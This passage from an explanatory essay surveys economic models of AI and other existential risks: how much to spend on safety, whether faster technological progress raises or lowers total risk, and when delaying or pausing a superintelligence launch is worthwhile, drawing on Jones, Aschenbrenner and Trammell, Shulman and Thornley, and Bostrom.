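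The essay also considers a six-month pause before deployment, which lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It reports that the pause raises welfare by up to 3.27% if utility levels off slowly and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. In all other cases it reports a loss, because the benefits of growth arrive later. Those losses are difficult to reproduce. With γ at 2, a 2% discount rate and a hazard of 0.9%, a direct calculation gives a gain of about 0.2%.

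Finally, the essay considers the case where society can choose the length of the pause. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either utility levelled off slowly or the discount rate was low. On 14 August 2025 the author added a correction explaining that the code had settled on local optima, which are choices that beat similar choices but not necessarily all the others. New code found worthwhile pauses that are missing from the original table, so that table is poor evidence against pausing.

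Aschenbrenner and Trammell think growth could make later years safer, but neither model includes this effect. Both models also leave out spending on safety, which Jones addressed separately.

### Paying for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much society should pay to reduce the danger if it will develop the AI regardless. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 6% to 12% of GDP a year.

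Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount. The pandemic was also short, whereas his proposal involves spending every year for a decade or more.

The $100,000 is the most a person should pay to eliminate the risk completely. What society should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys, and Jones has to assume this. In his baseline case:

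- the risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives after ten years;
- no amount of spending can eliminate more than half of it;
- spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part;
- γ is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

Further spending has diminishing returns, since each additional year's GDP removes half of whatever removable risk remains.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives results between 5.9%, when money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, when the planner also values one future generation as large as the present one. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because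 the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026).

These shares look too high, even on Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or nearly $90,000 per person at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses here. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

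The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his equation counts ten years of spending as one. If the equation counts all ten years, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing. With the same correction, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk.

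Large spending could still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although he doesn't tie those figures to the coming decade. Spending might also reduce risk more than he assumes, especially at first, when society can take the cheapest measures.

### A much lower tolerance for risk

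Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% in their main case, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with γ at 2.

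With γ at 2, Growiec and Prettner's limit on acceptable risk is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, even though AI produces faster growth in their model. Most of the difference comes from how much they value life. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. The value of a statistical life would be around $700 million instead of $10 million. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption and everything else in their main case stays the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

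The same planner would accept guaranteed extinction, as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took control. At a 3% discount rate, welfare 196 years from now counts 0.28% as much as welfare today, so losing everything after that date is as bad as a 0.28% risk of extinction now. Anyone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive today will reject this discount rate and therefore both results.

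Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in their scenario grows by 30% a year. People would be left with an eighth of what they would have had, but consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so they would reach each level of consumption about seven years later.

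Like Jones's $100,000, this is the most that society should pay for complete safety, which is not available. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, citing an estimate that it spent about $50 million in 2020. A large willingness to pay supports that conclusion only if more spending would reduce the risk.

### A package of measures

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI risks would pass the cost-benefit test that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution, without assuming infinite growth or an unlimited budget. The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

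They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. They use Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics) to derive a risk of about 1.85% for the coming decade. They assume the package would reduce this by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They discount this over ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate American regulators use, which leaves $646 billion. Even on these cautious assumptions, the benefit exceeds the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount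 rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth funding even on a person-affecting view. Shulman and Thornley see this as a political advantage. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living voters for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose their support.

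### Guessed numbers

All of these answers rest on guesses about the size of the danger. Growiec and Prettner describe the probabilities in their scenarios as "rough numerical guesses". Jones's simulations show how much the answer varies with the assumptions, but the ranges he draws them from are guesses too. So although 65% of the simulations favour spending at least 1% of GDP, this doesn't mean there is a 65% chance that such spending is right.

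Break-even figures avoid part of the problem, because a decision-maker can use them to see which guesses would change the decision. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious valuation, their package is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by at least 0.062 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,600. Someone who doubts their estimate of 0.1 points needs to decide only whether the true figure is below that threshold. They support the estimate with a thought experiment in which the package prevents a global catastrophe in at least one of 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours. This makes the estimate easier to judge, but it adds no evidence that the package would work.

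Guesses about effectiveness differ even more than guesses about risk. The $400 billion package is about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline case, spending that much would lower the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. The benefit on their cautious valuation would then be about $32 billion, so the package would fail the test badly. Neither figure for the reduction in risk comes from measurement, but Shulman and Thornley's may be closer to the truth for early spending on specific measures against three different dangers, since Jones's comes from a general formula for AI alone.

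Pandemics are the exception because they have a historical record, and spending on AI safety has no comparable one. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. Pandemics this damaging have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent about one in five. Whether they would is still a matter of judgment, but that judgment doesn't depend on the probability of an event that has never happened.

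## Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

In Jones's models, a society that never uses the AI faces no existential risk, so faster growth always adds risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell object, in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the literature treats stopping technological progress as perfectly safe when some existing technology may already be dangerous. A world with nuclear weapons and laboratories that can engineer pathogens would remain at risk even if nobody invented anything else. Faster progress might end that danger sooner, in which case growth would make the world safer.

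### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* builds up the longer we spend in a dangerous state. Each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war. *Transition risk* comes from making a particular change, however much time passes before or after it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give the example of building an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown in advance. Faster progress shortens the time spent in a dangerous state, but it doesn't remove any of the dangerous changes.

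In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and applies it to the scenario in which 18 months of full-speed AI development carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. Half of the hazard in that scenario is state risk and half is transition risk. The table shows how cumulative risk would change with speed under this split and two others if precautions at each level of AI capability stayed the same.

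| | Half speed | Full speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transition risk | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half of each | 87.5% | 75% | 64.6% |
| All state risk | 93.8% | 75% | 50% |

If each kind of risk contributes half the hazard, the total at full speed is 1.39, or about 0.69 from each. Halving the speed doubles the hazard from state risk, so the total becomes 2.08 and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−2.08), or 87.5%. The even split is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. The table also omits the extra time a slower schedule would leave for safety research, which can reverse the ranking.

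### Why speed reduces state risk

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. Crossing a small stretch of technology, dA, takes dA/speed years, and each of those years carries a hazard of δ(A). Adding up all the stretches gives

total hazard = ∫ δ(A)/speed dA.

Doubling the speed halves the hazard that humanity incurs at each level, and so halves the total.

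For example, suppose that technology will pass through three stages of 50 years each at its present speed, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, and that the world is safe afterwards. The total hazard is 0.25, so the chance of survival is 78%. At double speed each stage lasts 25 years, the total hazard is 0.125, and the chance of survival is 88%.

People living through the faster version might think it was a mistake, because thirty years from now they would face a hazard of 0.3% a year, compared with 0.1% at the original speed. Over the first 50 years, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard from 0.05 to 0.10, and the benefit comes only later. Aschenbrenner and Trammell therefore point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, although caution about technology is usually associated with concern for the distant future.

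The argument holds only if the danger eventually ends. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may bring it forward. But a permanent increase in speed can sometimes make survival possible. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows by 2% a year, the total hazard over all time is 0.001/0.02, or 0.05, and the chance of survival is 95%. If technology instead rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2% of today's level, the hazard falls so slowly that the total grows without limit, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

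Stopping is worse still in this model, because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

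### Could the danger fall during a halt?

If technological progress stopped, rival countries could still settle their disputes, and governments could still learn to control the weapons they already have. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a related point about introducing a technology slowly, listing economic policies and legal rules among the safeguards that take time to put in place. If safety improves with time rather than with technology, slower progress can lower the total risk.

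Aschenbrenner and Trammell themselves construct a case in which faster progress raises the total risk. The hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but a separate safety factor reduces it over time. Suppose the hazard starts at 10% a century, and that better institutions alone would cut it to a quarter of that after one century and a ninth after two. If technology stops advancing, the total hazard over all time is 0.10 and humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If technology grows slowly, in proportion to the square root of time (counting today as century one), the total is 0.20 and the chance is 82%. If it grows in proportion to time to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

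The case for faster progress depends on what produces safety. Faster research brings vaccines and better detection of new diseases sooner. But trust between governments may take a generation to build, however fast research goes, and a new weapon may be developed before that trust exists.

### When only some technologies speed up

The calculation also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Suppose people will learn to engineer deadly viruses in 20 years and to stop any such virus in 40, with a hazard of 0.5% a year in between.

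| What arrives in half the time | Virus engineering | Defence | Years of danger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 | 90.5% |
| Both | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 95.1% |
| Virus engineering only | Year 10 | Year 40 | 30 | 86.1% |
| Defence only | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 | 100% |

Speeding up both technologies helps, but speeding up the defence alone helps twice as much, and speeding up virus engineering alone does harm. Aschenbrenner and Trammell agree that supporting vaccines and discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of research as a whole. Few real decisions change that overall pace. More money for AI, for instance, speeds up AI much more than it speeds up arms control. To apply the general argument to AI, one has to show that AI brings forward the technologies that would end the danger.

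### Danger from progress itself

Transition risk depends on how the annual hazard responds to speed. Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume this hazard is proportional to speed^ζ, where ζ is a constant. One unit of progress takes 1/speed years, so the risk per unit of progress is proportional to speed^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because doubling the speed doubles the annual hazard but halves the number of years. Jones used this assumption in an earlier model, in which each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger twice as often doesn't make any one pull more dangerous.

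If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and doubles the total risk. This could happen if people needed to learn from one experiment before they could safely run the next. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the total risk by 29%. This might happen if one monitoring system could watch many experiments at once.

When ζ is 1, delaying a dangerous experiment by 50 years therefore does not change its risk. Never running the experiment removes the risk, but also gives up whatever it would have made possible.

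### The safest speed

Real progress probably involves both kinds of risk. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition hazard is 0.1% a year multiplied by speed². At speed 1, technology advances by one unit a year. Dividing both hazards by speed gives

risk per unit of progress = 0.1%/speed + 0.1% × speed.

Going faster reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest at speed 1, where the slope, −0.1%/speed² + 0.1%, is zero.

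| Speed | State risk per unit | Transition risk per unit | Total per unit | Time to cover 100 units | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 200 years | 77.9% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 100 years | 81.9% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.25% | 50 years | 77.9% |

Speeds 0.5 and 2 are equally dangerous overall, but at speed 2 people get the benefits in a quarter of the time. Anyone who prefers to have them sooner has no reason to choose a speed below 1, because going faster would bring more reward and less risk. Above 1, more reward comes with more risk. Going from speed 1 to speed 2 brings the full benefits 50 years earlier but lowers the chance of survival by four percentage points.

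The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* states its main result in a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article. The safest growth rate can be finite if the annual hazard rises faster than the rate of experimentation, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". In the example, the safest speed is the square root of the ratio of the state hazard to the transition hazard at speed 1. If the state hazard were only 0.025% a year, the safest speed would fall to 0.5, and with no state hazard, slower would always be safer.

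If the safest speed of progress is above zero, the world could still be moving slower or faster than that. Aschenbrenner and Trammell think the safest speed "may easily be high". Finding it would require knowing both how dangerous the present is and how much more dangerous haste makes each new technology, and estimates of either are mostly guesses.

The result also applies only over the whole journey. Someone who stopped at the start would face a hazard of 0.1% a year, compared with 0.2% at speed 1. If the danger ends after 100 units, the whole journey at speed 1 carries a total hazard of 0.20. Someone who stopped would take 200 years to accumulate the same total. Stopping is therefore safer over any period shorter than 200 years and more dangerous over any longer one.

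### The existential risk Kuznets curve

None of this explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Research on the economics of pollution offers a possible answer. Pollution may rise as a poor country industrialises and fall once its people can afford clean air, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk follows the same pattern.

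In the original model, researchers can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology, and society moves more of them to safety as it gets richer. Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chances of survival in the long run. In one case of the model, however, danger increases so strongly with the size of the economy, and research runs into diminishing returns so quickly, that a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

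*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. In the original model, risk comes from consumption, so a society can become safer by consuming less. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, and that without the link to consumption, the model gives little reason to expect those risks to fall.

The 2024 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote with Trammell, changes the model so that technology grows at a fixed rate and by itself makes the world more dangerous. Society then chooses what share of its potential consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The paper also begins with the state-risk argument, which doesn't depend on policy, and adds the analysis of transition risk.

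Let A be potential consumption, which rises with technology, and x the share that people actually consume, so that consumption C is A × x. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β. A 1% advance in technology raises the hazard by about α%, and giving up 1% of consumption lowers it by about β%. As long as some sacrifice is worthwhile, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × V,

where γ is relative risk aversion, as before, and V is the value of humanity's future. The left side measures the cost of giving up a small percentage of consumption, and the right side measures what that sacrifice gains by making a catastrophe less likely.

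In a poor society, even the smallest sacrifice for safety would lose people more utility than it gained, so they make none. They adopt each dangerous technology as it arrives, and the hazard rises. As they get richer, giving up 1% of consumption reduces their utility by less (when γ is above 1), and they have a more valuable future to lose. Eventually they start paying for safety, and the hazard falls. If γ is 2 and V has stopped growing, each doubling of consumption halves the hazard.

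Aschenbrenner and Trammell simulate this with growth of 2% a year, a discount rate of 2%, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. They start in 1949, when war between two nuclear powers first became possible. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

The hazard later falls slowly. With these numbers, its rate of decline approaches 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. People also give up a lot of consumption to reduce it, and their consumption ends up growing by only 0.8% a year although technology still grows by 2%. The parameters for growth, discounting and risk aversion are standard in macroeconomics, but the authors chose some of the others to make the curve clear, so the 65% is an illustration and not a forecast.

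### When the curve fails

Even with the best possible policy, humanity has a chance of lasting survival in this model only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, consumption drops out of the equation and V grows in proportion to time, so the hazard is eventually inversely proportional to time. The years from 100 to 200 then carry about as much total hazard as the years from 200 to 400 or from 400 to 800, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. If γ is below 1, people still value extra consumption enough to accept a constant level of danger forever. Faster growth can then shorten civilisation's life expectancy because the danger reaches that level sooner.

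Safety also has to be affordable, which in the model means that β is greater than α. Otherwise, a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further growth on safety still could not reduce the hazard. It could survive only by letting consumption fall to zero, which Aschenbrenner and Trammell regard as equivalent to the end of civilisation. This condition is also the weakest part of their answer to Thorstad. The new model no longer treats consumption as the source of danger, but it assumes that people can buy enough safety to keep up with technology, and that is largely what someone who doubts the Kuznets curve would dispute.

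Growth has to be fast enough to bring the hazard down. With the simulation's values, a society whose technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time would get rich too slowly to do this and would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

The model's planner acts for everyone, whereas real decisions about dangerous technology often involve rivals. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader quotes an objection from the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". The United States and the Soviet Union did not build their nuclear arsenals because their citizens were too poor to care about safety. If rivalry is the main cause of danger, growth gives each side more to protect but also more to spend on weapons. Shulman thinks countries that had solved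 this problem and understood the risks could combine high consumption with very little danger.

A recent model of AI companies supports the objection. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though building it has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of that market-size threshold and lowers it on the other. More wealth therefore doesn't necessarily make competitors more careful. Policies that change their incentives, such as limits on resources or ways for firms to make binding commitments, can help in some cases.

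Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual spending on safety is far from the best level. They think only a severe and lasting policy failure would have that effect, but an arms race could cause one.

### How policy changes transition risk

In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, faster progress can lower the total risk even when ζ is above 1, if policy responds well. Once society is giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1). That limit is 3 if β and γ are both 2, compared with 1 when there is no policy response. The policy response raises the limit because faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which leads the planner to give up more consumption for safety.

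Much of this effect comes from the assumption that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Suppose society has to halve its consumption for a year to halve the risk of one experiment. Two experiments in successive years require this cut twice, but two in the same year require it only once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works this way, because the same samples can reveal a leak from any laboratory, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. The authors say that their formula overemphasises shared safety measures. They think that in other plausible models, a policy response would probably not make faster progress tend to lower the total risk.

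### Is it better to pay for speed or for safety?

In the simulation, a sudden jump that moved technology forward by ten years would reduce the total hazard by 0.011 and raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. This gain comes from skipping ten years in which the hazard is slightly more than 0.1% a year.

Reducing the hazard directly can do much more. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one commenter suggests raising the share of resources spent on safety while keeping growth constant, and thinks most people who work on existential risk are already trying to do so. In the simulation, the total hazard from today onwards is about 0.43. Cutting each year's hazard by 10% would reduce this total by 0.043 and raise the chance of survival to about 68%. A cut of only 2.6% would do as much good as the ten-year jump.

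Moving technology forward by ten years would make survival less likely if it added a one-off transition risk of more than about 1.1%. That could easily happen on Ord's estimates for the next century, which Shulman and Thornley use. His 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics together come to about 0.08% a year, close to the simulation's current hazard. If those are state risks and his 10% for AI is a transition risk, a ten-year jump that raised the AI risk from 10% to just over 11% would cancel the benefit.

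Matt Clancy also treats growth and safety as separate aims in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He notes that in another of Jones's models, where inventors choose between conventional and safety technology, growth is not harmful in itself, but it competes with safety for resources and is less valuable. Standard growth models and historical data both suggest that societies give increasing priority to safety as they get richer, so he thinks safety deserves more consideration than faster growth, all else being equal. Faster growth could still be worthwhile in Aschenbrenner's model, because people would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

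Aschenbrenner and Trammell advise people who care only about survival to support safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. But in their simulation, even a long delay can be acceptable. Holding technology at today's level adds about 0.001 to the total hazard each year, so a measure that permanently cut the hazard by 10% would justify a delay of about 40 years.

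## When is it worth delaying a risky step to make it safer?

Postponing a dangerous technology gives researchers more time to find its faults, which reduces the risk from introducing it (transition risk). But other dangers continue in the meantime, including some the technology might have ended, so waiting increases the risk that builds up over time (state risk).

### The waiting rule

Suppose a step carries a risk p of catastrophe when someone takes it, and p falls over time as safety work proceeds. If the step succeeds, it ends the background danger. Until then, each year of waiting carries a hazard m. The chance of getting through both a wait of t years and the step itself is

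e^(−mt) × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer improves this chance as long as

yearly fall in p > m × (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the loss from each year of waiting. It includes the chance of success, 1 − p, because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the step would have caused one anyway.

Suppose a step has a 20% risk of destroying humanity. On an impersonal view, the main reason not to delay it is that something else might destroy humanity first. If that background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting a year lowers the chance of success by 0.1% × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points. On a person-affecting view, it also matters that some people alive today will die of ordinary causes before the benefits arrive. If 1% of the people alive today die each year, waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of benefiting by 0.8 points. Safety work that lowers the risk by half a point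 a year therefore justifies waiting on the first view but not on the second.

The difference remains large when safety work goes faster. Suppose it removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| | Best wait | Risk when the step is taken | Chance of getting through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal view, 0.1% a year | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| Person-affecting view, 1% a year | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |

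Taking the step at once would give an 80% chance of success on either view. The best delay for humanity, 29 years, would give someone alive today only a 74% chance of benefiting, so that person would be better off with no delay.

If safety work removes risk at a constant proportional rate r, then under the rule the planner should go ahead once p falls to m/(m + r). With a background risk of 0.5% a year and the same 10% progress, that threshold is 4.5%. An impersonal planner can therefore rationally accept a risk of a few percent, because other dangers also make waiting risky. If the background risk never falls, the planner should eventually take the step however dangerous it remains, since a catastrophe is otherwise certain.

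Even if a delay would remove the 20% risk completely, it is worth waiting at most 223 years if the hazard during the wait is 0.1% a year, or 22 years if it is 1%. Over a longer wait, the accumulated hazard would exceed 20%.

A government that fears destruction by a rival may estimate its own yearly hazard at 1% when humanity's is 0.1%. It would then go ahead at a risk of 8.7%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell below 1%. Publishing a safety technique could make a catastrophe more likely if it led such a government to launch at a risk of 8% when everyone would otherwise have waited much longer.

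### The cost of starting late

The impersonal calculation so far includes only the danger of waiting, but delay also makes the good future start later. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that this loss is extremely large because very advanced technology could support a huge population of happy people across the reachable universe, and each year of delay is a year in which those people do not live.

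Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about developing technology safely than quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

If a good future would last a billion years at a steady level of value, losing 1% of its expected value is as bad as losing 10 million of those years. A one-year delay is then as bad as a ten-millionth of a percentage point of risk. In the earlier example, the background danger made a year's wait as bad as 0.08 percentage points of risk, about 800,000 times as much. An impersonal planner who hurries should therefore do so because something might destroy humanity during the wait, since the delay itself matters very little.

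The figure of 10 million years depends on giving distant lives full weight. With a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by about 1%, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year.

### A 97% break-even risk

People alive today will not see most of those billions of years, and many may not live long enough to benefit from a technology that arrives late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers what would be best for them, setting aside future generations. It compares launching a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

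The simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

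which is true for any risk below about 97%. The table shows how this break-even risk changes with the length and quality of life after a successful launch.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

Bostrom denies that this makes a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only which option gives the longer average life. It treats every extra year as equally valuable, so people should be indifferent to a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He points out that few would accept it. The model also leaves out the option of launching later.

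### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom next lets the risk fall by a constant percentage each year and asks which launch date gives living people the longest life expectancy. His condition for waiting is almost the same as the rule above:

yearly fall in p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁,

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (2.5% a year, to match 40 remaining years) and m₁ is the death rate after it (0.07%). The last term is a small credit for the ordinary year of life that people enjoy while they wait, which is worth about 1/1,400 of what they hope to gain. At a risk of 20%, a year's wait costs 1.9 points.

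The table uses his formula to calculate the best delay in years.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 2.0 |

For most levels of starting risk, an early launch is better if safety work progresses either very slowly or very fast. Very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur while waiting, and very fast progress makes a short wait sufficient. Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is high and safety work makes moderate or slow progress.

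The best delay can be short enough to leave a high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model is after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%.

The death rate of 2.5% a year also makes these delays too short. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, but the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or just under 0.8% of the world's population. If people had 40 years left on average and their death rate stayed constant, many would die early, whereas most real deaths come in old age. With a rate of 1%, the best delay in the same example rises from 8.8 years to 23. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the best delay clearly depends heavily on this simplification.

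### Discounting and longer lives

The later models add assumptions one at a time. Bostrom first discounts future years at 3%, then makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and finally gives extra years diminishing value. In the last model, doubling someone's discounted total of good years makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would turn down the coin flip. These are the best delays for two of the cases above, with the risk at launch in brackets.

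| Assumptions, added in turn | 50% risk, falling 5% a year | 20% risk, falling 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8.8 years (32%) | 3.2 years (10%) |
| 3% discount rate | 15.3 years (23%) | 3.7 years (9%) |
| Life twice as good after success | 5.7 years (37%) | 1.5 years (14%) |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 9.1 years (31%) | 2.7 years (11%) |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries people might gain by much more than the value of the next few years, which they might lose. If life would be better after the launch, that favours hurrying, since each year of waiting is a year without the improvement. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, a planner with a 3% discount rate should launch immediately only if the risk was below 52% in the first case and 20% in the second. Above those levels, waiting raises the chance of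 reaching that life by enough to justify the delay.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch would bring everyone, so a short delay barely reduces that person's life expectancy. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, delaying a launch that has a 20% risk of failure by a year lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by about 8 percentage points. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

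If a medical breakthrough made people confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, they might reasonably prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer AI, since most of them would live to see it. The main models do not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. If it is fairly likely within a few decades, the models overstate what living people would lose by waiting.

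### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety work probably varies in speed. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help. He divides this period into a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and a long period in which the risk barely falls.

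Suppose a finished system has a 20% risk, and researchers halve this in the first three months of a pause and halve it again over the following year. After that, the risk falls by only 5% of its current level each year. Fifteen months into the pause, the risk is 5%, and another year would lower it by 0.25 percentage points. With the 2.5% death rate, the loss from waiting that year would be 2.3 percentage points, so the pause should end.

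This is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", or developing the technology quickly and then pausing before deploying it. In many versions of the model, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Speeding up development can even be worthwhile to reach the period when safety work is most productive.

The advice to keep the pause short comes from the person-affecting view. In the example with a 5% risk after fifteen months, an impersonal planner facing a 0.1% background risk would lose only about 0.1 percentage points by waiting another year. That planner should continue the pause for another 19 years, until the risk is about 1.9%.

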